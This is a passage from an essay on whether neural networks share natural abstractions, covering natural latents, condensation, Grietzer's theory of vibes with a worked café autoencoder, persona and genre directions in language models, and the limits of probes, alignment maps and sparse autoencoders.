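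That prediction could come true without damaging the cluster account much. Suppose trees and shrubs are equally common and form two bell curves on a single scale, each with a standard deviation of 1, with centres 6 units apart. A learner with these figures gives a plant halfway between the centres a 50 per cent chance of being a tree. A second learner puts the centre for trees slightly further out, at 6.4, and gives the same plant a 22 per cent chance. The two learners still agree almost perfectly on a typical tree. Small differences in the parameters matter mainly at the border, so two networks could classify borderline plants such as hazels differently while having nearly the same object. Disagreement about typical trees such as oaks would damage the account much more.

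A single latent works badly for categories that nest inside one another, as most of ours do, and this is a bigger problem for the cluster account. If both samples contain oaks, both contain acorns and lobed leaves, and the parameters of "tree" in general don't explain that coincidence, so mediation fails. Alice could fix this by adding the parameters for oaks, pines and palms to her latent. But then a sample without palms would no longer determine the latent, so redundancy would fail.

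### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles nested categories by allowing a separate latent for each group of observations. *Condensation*, Demski's review of the theory, compares its goals and methods to those of natural latents. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* contrasts it with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also keeps the description short, but sorts the information into separate "droplets" so that someone can answer a typical question by looking up only a few.

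Four photographs, two of one tree and two of another, can show the difference. All four share a season (summer or winter), the two pictures of each tree share a species (oak or pine), and each picture has its own lighting (sunny or dull). Each of these facts is one bit. If every picture shows all three clearly, the set contains one bit for the season, two for the species and four for the lighting, or seven in total.

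One could pack all seven bits into a single latent. This is perfect compression, but anyone who wanted to know about the first photograph would have to retrieve all seven bits to learn three. With separate latents for the season, each tree's species and each picture's lighting, they would retrieve only the three bits the photograph contains.

Eisenstat's score generalises this count. Write $Y_B$ for the latent that contributes to exactly the observations in the set $B$. For any set $A$ of observations, one adds up the latents that contribute to any member of $A$:

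$$\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}H\big(Y_B\mid\text{all latents with larger sets that include }B\big)\;\ge\;H(X_A)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the observations in $A$ contain, and a condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every $A$. The photographs have a perfect condensation, but they have no natural latent across all four, because the season alone doesn't explain why two of them both show an oak, and the species of the first tree can't be recovered from pictures of the second.

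If two agents both perfectly condense the same data, their latents correspond in the sense that each latent, together with the broader ones above it, is a function of the matching group in the other agent's model. *Elementary condensation* summarizes this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data. A natural latent is a special case in which one latent covers all the observations and each observation keeps a remainder that it doesn't share with the others.

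Perfect condensations are rare, however, and Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* acknowledges that he can say little yet about imperfect ones. One of his examples is a visual scene with a large latent for the approximate position and orientation of a tree and smaller ones for its branches. To show that two agents share the large latent, the theory requires that they can recover it without relying on the details of any one branch. That is reasonable if the tree is much larger than its branches. But if the main limbs make up most of the tree, an observer who skips one may get the overall shape wrong, and the theory's conditions conflict.

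Eisenstat also considers a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down by chance. Two agents can describe the same path by recording its height at different points. Each of one agent's latents then depends mostly on a few of the other's, so the two sets don't match one to one. If trees were like this, two learners could have the same information about a wood and still divide it into different objects.

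### Different goals, different categories

Harwood doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he argues that when cognitive systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost always because the systems themselves are similar. He illustrates this with a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

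An agent with plenty of memory can get a perfect score without the category "top half" by storing a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. If training penalises long programs, it will probably favour a shorter one that sorts squares into top and bottom. Harwood then keeps the penalty but changes the goal, so that a second agent scores for white squares on the outer rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four block. That agent would presumably form the categories "rim" and "middle" and not need "top half". The two agents would then have different categories despite having the same board, view of it and memory limits.

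Sensors also matter, since a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Harwood concludes that the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. He finds this uncomfortably close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

Wentworth replied in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*. He agreed that the environments must be mostly the same but rejected the other conditions, at least for capable systems. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions for us as our abilities grew. He argued that systems with different goals should converge too, if their goals reward general-purpose ability and they achieve it, because full generality requires nearly all the natural abstractions. A narrower agent will typically use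 some of them. An agent could avoid them altogether by simulating every particle, but Wentworth expects this to require an exponentially large amount of computing or data.

The pixel game is weaker evidence than it looks because its board starts in a random state. No pixel carries information about any other, so the only natural latent in the starting board is a trivial one that never varies. Any useful categories must therefore come from the learner's goal. In a forest, by contrast, bark in one place predicts leaves in another, whatever the observer wants.

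Another commenter put both agents on the same board. The first then has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle", since it has to predict what the second will do. The category "weed" could spread the same way, because even a machine that never gardens may need to predict which plants people will pull up. So some categories that arise from one agent's interests can become part of everyone else's environment.

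Wentworth's reply leaves a loophole. If two systems fail to converge, a defender can always say that one of them wasn't general enough, and without an independent measure of generality, nothing could count against the hypothesis. Wentworth accepts in principle that the hypothesis could fail, and he calls a lack of convergence between systems with different pressures and goals one of the standard things that would falsify it. He also predicts that weaker agents' categories should come from a discrete list instead of a continuum. An agent might track a tree's height, its age or both, but it should not track the height raised to the power 0.7 and multiplied by the age.

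### Who divides up the world?

A reader of an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, worried that the approach was circular because it seemed to start from "dogs are things" and work backwards to a definition that dogs would satisfy. The reader thought thermodynamics had done better because it started from the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its abstractions later.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example also comes from thermodynamics. It is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature satisfies the redundancy condition because one can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. It satisfies the mediation condition because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

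Critics object that even this case depends on a choice. The positions and velocities of molecules vary continuously, so a gas has infinitely many exact states. To compute Boltzmann's entropy, a physicist divides the possible states into cells, a step called coarse-graining, and counts the cells that fit the gas's large-scale description. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size or shape of the cells. Without coarse-graining, the entropy of an isolated gas would never rise, because the exact laws of motion preserve it. On this view, observers with other instruments or interests could choose different cells and get different "natural" variables.

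The objection applies more to entropy than to temperature. Making all the cells half as large adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so the constant drops out. Temperature is therefore the same across a whole family of choices, but someone could still group the states in a contrived way that makes it disappear, much as someone could classify things as "grue".

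Natural latents face a similar problem, because the theorem starts from a division of the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$ that both agents accept. Suppose two saplings both grow more than usual in a wet year and less in a dry one, and are otherwise independent. Either sapling's growth reveals whether the year was wet, so "wet year" is a natural latent. The same facts can also be recorded as the average of the two growths and the difference between them. The average still reveals whether the year was wet, but the difference reveals nothing about it. This removes the redundancy, even though the new numbers contain exactly the same information.

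A defender can answer that physics favours the first description. Causes act locally, and eyes and cameras receive light from one place at a time, so a learner gets one sapling and then the other. That seems right for saplings but is less clear as a general rule, because physicists routinely describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them.

### From the theorem to a trained network

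To apply the theorem to two actual networks, one would have to show that they meet its conditions, and training guarantees none of them. The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the networks agree about observations. Two language models trained on different texts assign different probabilities to the same sentence. An image network and a language model receive different kinds of observations, so someone would first have to specify which pixels correspond to which words.

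Something can satisfy the mediation condition easily without being an object. A language model's activations, taken together, mediate between the earlier part of a text and the model's predictions, because the text can affect the predictions only through them. But the full set of activations is far too large to count as an object, and the theorem doesn't imply that some small, separate part of it also mediates.

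Even when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, that function may be infeasible to compute. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If Bob stored the information "tree" only in a form scrambled by one of these, all of it would be present, as measured by entropy, but no practical probe would find it. Networks have no obvious reason to encrypt their categories, but a proof based only on entropy can't rule out milder versions of the problem. To find an object, a researcher needs to know something about how the network encodes it.

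The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that can use only limited information to make its predictions should tend to arrive at it. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Both arguments are plausible for a network with limited capacity, but neither is a theorem about training. Evidence that separate networks converge would fit the hypothesis but wouldn't show that these pressures were the cause. The research effort is also small, equivalent to between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

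Language models pose a further difficulty because their observations are pieces of text. If the corpus is split at random into two halves and the latent is how English speakers use the word "tree", either half is large enough to reveal that usage, which may also account for most of what the halves have in common about trees. A convention of English can therefore come close to meeting both conditions, and two models trained on English might share it as reliably as they share a category that comes from the plants themselves.

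## Is a vibe an object that a network could find?

No single lamp or armchair gives a café its vibe, so anyone who wants to find a vibe in a network must first decide what sort of pattern to look for. Peli Grietzer's essay in Glass Bead suggests one. He thinks that part of what a person grasps in a vibe resembles what an autoencoder learns from a collection of examples. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its inputs after compressing each one into a much shorter list of numbers. (Sparse autoencoders are a variant with a longer list that consists mostly of zeros.)

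### Three cafés and one number

Grietzer imagines an autoencoder called Hal that learns from many images of faces, recordings of jungle sounds or scans of city maps. For each file, an encoder outputs a few numbers, and a decoder produces an approximate copy of the file from them. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error across the collection, which is the difference between the files and their copies. A few numbers can't hold every detail, so Hal can make accurate copies only by using regularities that many of the files share.

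We can work through a small version by hand. Suppose someone scores three cafés on how dim the lights are, how soft the seats are and how slow the music is, where zero is the level in an ordinary café. The scores are (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (2, 5, 3), and the autoencoder has to store each café as a single number, $z$. Before training, suppose the decoder copies $z$ into all three places. The best $z$ is then the average of a café's scores. For the second café this is 3.33, so the copy is (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) and the squared errors add up to 4.67. The total for all three cafés is 10.

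Training changes the decoder's multipliers a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the total, and adjusts the encoder to match. Apart from the choice of scale for $z$, it ends with

$$z=\frac{x_1+2x_2+x_3}{6},\qquad (\hat x_1,\hat x_2,\hat x_3)=(z,\,2z,\,z)$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the café's scores, and the hats mark the copy. The second café now gets $z=2.5$ and a copy of (2.5, 5, 2.5), with an error of 0.5. The third café gets the same $z$ and copy, so $z$ no longer distinguishes the two. The total error has fallen from 10 to 1, the lowest that a network of this simple kind can reach with one number. $z$ works roughly as a measure of cosiness even though nobody gave the network the category "cosy", although somebody did choose the three scores.

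### The canon

Grietzer calls the set of all inputs that a trained autoencoder can copy without error its canon. In the example, the canon consists of (1, 2, 1) and all its multiples, including (4, 8, 4), which describes none of the actual cafés. Only one of the three cafés is in the canon, though the other two come close. The canon is therefore an idealised version of the collection. A café with dim lights, slow music and hard chairs, (3, −3, 3), has two scores that would suit the collection, but the combination doesn't. It gets $z=0$, so the autoencoder copies it as a perfectly ordinary café, with an error of 27.

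On this account, a vibe is the unity of a set of things that one can see as varying along the same few dimensions. Any two cafés in the canon differ only in $z$, so they can be compared directly. Grietzer considers this comparability inseparable from the vibe. Someone who grasps a style can judge both whether a thing has it and how two things that have it differ.

Grietzer describes the members of a canon as "individually complex but collectively simple". Recording one café from the canon takes three numbers without the decoder and four with it, because the decoder needs three multipliers as well as the café's $z$. But all the cafés share the same multipliers, so two cafés take five numbers instead of six, and a hundred take 103 instead of 300. The decoder saves numbers only for a collection, which fits the idea that a vibe belongs to the collection and not to its members. Grietzer's own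 example is the "64k intro", a genre of computer art in which programmers fit a lush visual world into 64 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the memory such a world usually needs. Everything in that world, from the buildings to the surface textures, is built from a small stock of repeated forms.

Grietzer also claims that a small sample of the canon is enough to reproduce the autoencoder, which is why he thinks people share vibes through examples. In the café case one example is enough, since (4, 8, 4) fixes the ratio 1:2:1 and with it the whole network, but only because we already know how simple the network is. Two more complicated networks could match on a small sample and differ elsewhere, as in Goodman's puzzle about "grue", so the person who receives the examples must already share some of the sender's assumptions.

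Grietzer's main literary example is Franz Kafka, whose readers learn to notice something Kafkaesque in a trip to the bank, a break-up or a police interrogation, partly because Kafka's invented world contains good likenesses of them. Grietzer's Harvard dissertation, *Ambient Meaning* (2018), presents this as a mathematical version of the Romantic idea that literature can convey an understanding of the world too complex to put into words. He makes a similar case in the essay *Why Poetry Is a Variety of Mathematical Experience* (RealClearBooks, 2023).

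In a later talk, *Feelings of Structure in Life, Art, and Neural Nets*, Grietzer (2024) makes the stronger claim that the dense vibe of an artwork can model the "causal-material structure" of the world people live in. An autoencoder doesn't establish this, since the café network would learn the same $z$ even if the three cafés were alike by chance.

The theory may also count too many things as vibes. Grietzer accepts that any set fits some possible vocabulary, so he requires a limited one. But the leaves of a single oak also vary along a few dimensions, such as length, width and depth of lobe, and we would normally call them a kind of leaf, not a vibe. Having a compact canon therefore seems to be a property that vibes share with other categories rather than a definition of "vibe".

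In Grietzer's theory, a whole network corresponds to one vibe because it has learned from only one collection. A vibe would also be harder to find in a large language model because the model learns from almost every kind of text. The object corresponding to the vibe would have to be a small part of the model's activations that plays the same role as the whole café autoencoder.

### Is "chill" a style?

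Grietzer uses "vibe" and "style" almost interchangeably. Robin James, a philosopher who writes about pop music, objects to this in *Is a vibe the same thing as a style?*, a post on her blog It's Her Factory. She defines a style by its contents, such as the guitars, vocals and drums that rock traditionally has. She thinks a vibe depends on how the contents are aligned, whatever they are. Her best example is "liminal space", the vibe that people find in an office corridor, a loading dock and a hotel atrium at night. These places contain different objects, but in each place the objects make people notice that nothing is happening.

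James's other example is "chill". A Spotify playlist of chill songs from the 1980s includes songs by Madonna, Ryuichi Sakamoto, U2 and Miami Sound Machine. The songs have little in common except that each is toned down for its genre. In the introduction to her book *Good Vibes Only*, James compares such a vibe to an outline that different sets of features can fill.

James draws the contrast between contents and alignment too sharply, since the ratio 1:2:1 in the café example is itself a fact about the cafés' contents. But "toned down" suggests a more precise difference. Suppose we score songs for energy and speed. A typical country song is (6, 7) and a chill one (3, 5), while a typical jazz song is (4, 5) and a chill one (1, 3). The two chill songs have different scores, but each differs from the typical song in its genre by (−3, −2). An autoencoder trained only on chill songs would mostly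 learn how chill country differs from chill jazz. To find "chill", a researcher would also need typical songs, and would look for a shift that the genres share.

James also gives a reason for doubt. She cites the writer Liz Pelly, who was told by a Spotify employee that nobody at the company could agree on what "chill" meant. If so, a network could learn how people use the tag without the music itself having much of a pattern.

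### Two chapters of *The Trial*

Whatever form a vibe takes, it would be useful to know whether it is a natural latent. A natural latent must meet two conditions, redundancy and mediation. Redundancy means that any one part reveals it, and mediation means that it explains everything the parts have in common. Grietzer's essay is older than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and the analysis here is independent of both.

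In Kafka's *The Trial*, a court prosecutes a bank official called Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. The novel's vibe is largely redundant across two of its chapters, because a reader who knows what "Kafkaesque" means could recognise it from either one, though perhaps not from a single sentence about a staircase.

Mediation fails badly, because the chapters also share a plot and characters. Knowing that a novel is Kafkaesque doesn't tell anyone the hero's name, but a reader who has met Josef K. in one chapter expects him in the next. If a thousand names were equally likely beforehand, the name alone is worth

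$$\log_2 1000\approx 10\text{ bits}$$

of shared information that the vibe leaves unexplained. The court, the arrest and the other characters add more.

This failure matters less than one might expect, because the theorem requires only Bob's latent to mediate, and Alice's can be the vibe alone. If Bob's latent accounts for everything the chapters share, it must also contain the vibe, though perhaps only mixed in with the plot and characters.

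Condensation doesn't separate them either if the only data are the chapters of this novel. It sorts information by which observations that information contributes to, and the hero's name and the vibe both contribute to every chapter, so they end up in the same latent. Adding *The Metamorphosis*, whose hero is Gregor Samsa, would help, because the name "Josef K." contributes only to the first book's chapters, while the vibe contributes to both books. The vibe would still share a latent with anything else that Kafka's books have in common, such as his German, until the collection includes Kafkaesque books by other writers. A network trained on a whole library therefore has a basis for separating vibes from plots that a network trained on one novel lacks.

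Greater variety weakens redundancy, however. The entry "New Jersey" hardly suggests Koenig's rain/grey/British vibe on its own. Suppose each item in a collection points to the right one of two vibes 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would need about a hundred items to be wrong only 2 per cent of the time. People need far fewer, presumably because they notice combinations instead of counting votes. For example, Wellington boots could suggest a farm, but probably not when they appear next to *Brideshead Revisited*.

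### Directions for characters and genres

Personality is a good test case in language models because it affects a whole answer and not just one word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose the labels first, listing 275 roles (editor, jester, oracle and so on) with the help of a language model. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Another language model judged how well each answer expressed the role, and the researchers dropped the answers that didn't. They then averaged the activations in a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers. This gave them directions for the roles, much as a similar method gave Chen and colleagues (2025) "persona vectors" for character traits.

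Lu and colleagues then looked for structure among these labelled directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection varies most. It does essentially the same job as the café autoencoder, finding the few numbers that allow the best straight-line reconstruction. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70 per cent of the variation among several hundred role vectors. The largest component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. After looking at which roles lay at either end, the researchers interpreted it as similarity to the model's default assistant persona.

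The roles' positions on this component had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The third component matched much less well, with a similarity of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either. A second run with 240 traits instead of roles also produced a leading component that separated assistant-like traits, such as "calm" and "methodical", from "flippant" and "bitter". The method can only find differences among the items on its lists, so it would miss a personality that nobody had thought to name, unless that personality was a mixture of the others.

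Gemma's base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, gave nearly identical components. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the components come from the original training corpus. But they gave the base version answers that the assistant version had written, so the match may partly reflect the content of those answers. In ordinary chat answers, the persona components explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to content and syntax.

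A study of musical genre relied on human labels even more. Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, chose 50 genres and eight of Spotify's scales, including danceability, energy and tempo. They divided each scale into six ranges, giving about 1.7 million possible positions. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to place each genre in this space, which they called "8D vibe space" in the prompt. They repeated the request in 47 wordings, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm feeling jazz".

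The 47 answers for a genre fell on an average of 12.5 different positions. Their mean distance from the genre's centre was 0.156, compared with 0.765 for random points. This agreement is less surprising because every wording contained the genre's name. The improvement over chance was smaller for accuracy, which is a harder test. The model's centre for a genre was 0.46 away from the centre in data on about 15 million songs, compared with 0.66 when centres were paired at random. Rothenfusser and Blando concede that the method is very indirect, because it uses the model's written answers rather than its activations.

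Most changes of wording moved different genres in unrelated directions. Only "Let's chill with some [genre] music" moved them consistently. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, "chill" is therefore something like a shared shift, which fits James's account of it well. However, a model could have learned this from what people write about music, without any grasp of how music sounds.

### Finding the pattern before the name

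Researchers can also find directions in a model's activations first and label them afterwards. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) has a language model answer the same prompt many times, with a setting that makes the answers vary more. Principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation in the activations, and an automatic step labels each direction from the answers at its two ends. The labels for the top two directions in Qwen3.5-4B matched the stylistic differences that people had asked for with 72.8 per cent precision, but captured only 43.6 per cent of those differences. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, precision was 35.3 per cent, because its leading directions mostly tracked the structure of the answers rather than their style. The largest pattern in a model's activations therefore need not be one that people would call a vibe.

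*From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) contrasts probes, which need labels such as genre or emotion, with sparse autoencoders, which have found features for timbre and texture in music generators without labels. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) reports that some of the patterns found with sparse autoencoders are well-established musical concepts, while others are regularities that need further study.

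The nearest thing to Grietzer's proposal is a method for images. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts*, define a vibe as the most relevant attributes that two or more images share. For a violinist and a guitarist, it is the instrument and how the musician holds it, not the colour of the background. The method can start from just two pictures and no labels. It proceeds as follows:

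1. An existing image network, DINO, turns small patches of both pictures into long lists of numbers.
2. The method connects patches according to how similar their lists are, and calculates the main patterns in this web of connections.
3. A small encoder learns, in under 30 seconds, to compress each patch into about six numbers that preserve those patterns. A decoder learns to turn the six numbers into features of a second image network, CLIP.
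4. The method moves in steps from one picture's numbers to the other's, and an image generator draws the result. Halfway from a violin to a guitar, it draws something like a lute.

People supplied names only in the evaluation, where raters first identified the main attribute that two pictures shared and then ranked the blends from four methods. On the hardest pairs from a collection of amusing lookalikes, they preferred Vibe Space 60 per cent of the time and OpenAI's image model 20 per cent. On the easiest pairs, they preferred OpenAI's model 40 per cent of the time and Vibe Space 27 per cent. The collection had only 44 pairs, so 60 per cent is probably nine pairs out of fifteen. On 300 pairs of architectural designs, they preferred Vibe Space 42 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 39 per cent for averaging the two images' CLIP features.

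The raters agreed only weakly about the lookalikes, although Yang and colleagues describe them as fairly consistent. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 to 0.33, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters may have seen different vibes in the same pair, or seen the same vibe and disagreed about which picture blended it best.

An attribute shared by two images is an object in a model only if it recurs across inputs. The method shows this in a limited way, because it can take the change from one picture to another and apply it to a third, for example to turn a portrait of Leonardo DiCaprio into a playing card. But the six numbers come from a small encoder that the researchers trained on those particular pictures, and it would have produced six numbers for almost any pair. DINO's features must contain the similarities that the encoder preserves, but DINO may have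 no single object for the vibe.

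## Does a language model contain stable objects, or does the reading tool create them?

Tools for reading language models can have the same fault as the Vibe Space encoder, which gives an answer for almost any input. If a tool produces sensible-looking categories even from a network that has learned nothing, then getting "tree" from it is weak evidence that the model contains such an object. The risk is greatest when the question is read as one about method, because the researcher then has no labels to check the results against.

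### Probes can succeed on random labels

Probes need labels, so they can't find categories without human concepts as a guide. A probe can also succeed when the model doesn't represent the category being tested. Activations carry a lot of information about which word the model is processing, and a probe with enough capacity can learn to attach almost any labels to those words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with meaningless labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adverb. If "tree" were assigned the adverb tag, it would count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can solve this "control task" only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

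On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Because the larger probe did nearly as well on the random tags, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and reduced its accuracy on the real tags by almost nothing.

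A probe that separates tree words from other nouns may have memorised the labels for "oak", "willow" and "pine". To check, a researcher could train the same probe on an equally large set of nouns picked at random. They could also leave some species, such as "hornbeam", out of the training examples, because a probe that had only memorised a list would have no basis for classifying them.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "leaves" can be a noun or a verb, and may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends partly on the activations,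 so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

### A flexible enough mapping fits almost any algorithm

Interventions look like better evidence than probes, because they test whether the network uses the information. In a common version, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and guesses which part of the activations holds one of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two sentences, copy that part from the second run into the first, and see whether the network's output changes in the same way the algorithm's would.

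A variable rarely has a few units to itself, so the researcher first trains an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list, one section of which is supposed to hold the variable. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, provided that:

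- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some setting of each layer's activations leads to every possible output;
- the network has enough units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks. They also tried the idea on Pythia, a family of small language models built for research. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm stores the order of the two names as one bit and uses it to pick the answer. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a flexible map, however, the researchers got a 100 per cent match between the algorithm and untrained models of every size, whose weights were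 still random numbers.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the maps they trained also worked on test sentences of the same type that were held back from training. A researcher with a flexible enough map could presumably "find" a variable for "tree" in a network that had learned nothing about trees.

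Linear maps were more selective, coming close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. This is a reason to prefer them if models encode their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports that assumption by noting that no non-linear causal variable was known in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do have some. But researchers have mostly used linear tools, which would probably miss a non-linear variable.

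### Thirty-two classes without names

An early attempt to extract categories without naming them was latent subclass learning, the method of *Asking without Telling*. It starts from one coarse question, such as whether a phrase is the name of something. The classifier computes 32 scores from a phrase's activations $x$, one for each unnamed class, and combines them into a single probability:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\frac{S}{1+S},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{32}e^{w_i\cdot x}$$

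Here $w_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$. If one score is 3 and the others are far below zero, $S$ is about 20 and the probability is about 95 per cent. One high score is enough for a "yes", and training doesn't specify which class should have the high score. The classifier could put everything in one class, so two further terms in the training objective reward it for using many classes overall and for assigning each phrase firmly to one.

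The researchers then compared the classes with human annotators' categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on people was 0.81 for ELMo but 0.48 for BERT, which tended to group people with countries and nationalities. On dates, BERT scored 0.70 and ELMo 0.38. Both models scored 0.03 or less on events, laws and languages. When the classifier received only BERT's starting list for each token, without any context, its classes showed almost no agreement with the annotators' categories.

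Since the method was the same for both models, the differences probably come from the models. But one possible cause is the trivial fact that BERT's tokenizer splits rare words such as surnames into pieces, which could make it harder to form a class for people.

For trees, the coarse question might be whether a phrase refers to a plant. If one class filled up with oaks, pines and palms while grasses went elsewhere, the distinction would have come from the activations, since no person supplied it. If no such class appeared, we would learn much less, because the method can miss categories that a model has. The researchers describe it as having high specificity but low power.

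### How a growing dictionary can lose "tree"

Sparse autoencoders don't need even a coarse label. They copy a language model's activations by way of a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. For an activation $x$, a typical version computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}f+b^{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f$ says how strongly each feature is active, if at all. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the copy $\hat x$, and these columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the $W$s and $b$s to reduce the loss

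$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the squared copying error. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by $\lambda$. $S$ is often the sum of the features' activations. A popular alternative, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token.

A toy example shows what makes this loss low. Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers and is (4, 1) at every mention of an oak and (4, −1) at every mention of a pine. The 4 represents what the two trees have in common. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $S$ be the number of active features and let $\lambda$ be 0.5.

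| Dictionary | Active features per mention | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tree" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "oak", "pine" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "tree", "broad leaf", "needle" | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice is "tree", which points along (1, 0) and copies both plants as (4, 0). With room for two, the best dictionary has "oak" and "pine" and no feature for trees in general. Room for a third feature doesn't change this, because copying an oak as "tree" plus "broad leaf" uses two features where "oak" alone would do. The model's activations are the same in all three rows, so whether the researcher finds an object for "tree" depends on the size of the dictionary they trained.

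Researchers have found this effect, called feature splitting, in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example in which a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits.

In a related problem, feature absorption, the dictionary still has a "tree" feature, but the feature can stay inactive on some trees. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case from earlier research in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion". Similarly, if a dictionary contains both "tree" and "oak", the "oak" direction already includes everything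 that oaks share with other trees, so activating "tree" as well would add 0.5 to the toy loss without improving the reconstruction.

That "tree" feature would respond to willows, pines and palms but not to oaks. The gap comes from the sparsity penalty, and the model may still treat oaks as trees in every way. But to a researcher examining the feature, it would look like a near-"tree" category of the kind that could pass the content reading. Anyone looking for alien categories with a sparse autoencoder has to rule out this effect of the penalty first.

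The penalty is also likely to hide vibes. Suppose a vibe adds only 0.5 to the activation, in its own direction, at each token of a long passage. Leaving it out adds 0.25 to the squared error per token, while a feature for it would add 0.5 to the penalty, so the total loss is lower without the feature. Averaging the activations over a thousand tokens, as Lu and colleagues did over whole answers to find their persona directions, might reveal the same vibe clearly.

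### Incomplete and divisible

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning unique, complete and indivisible ones. They compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They also used two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger dictionary. In the toy case, adding "oak" to the dictionary that contains only "tree" makes the copy worse. Both features respond to an oak, so the copy becomes (8, 1) and the squared error rises from 1 to 16. The fix for this overlap is to replace "tree" with both "oak" and "pine". If adding a feature improves the copy instead, the smaller dictionary was missing something.

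Leask and colleagues found both kinds. They sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Features in the larger dictionary tended to improve the copy if their similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 met this condition. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar feature. A small dictionary can therefore lack a category that the activations contain.

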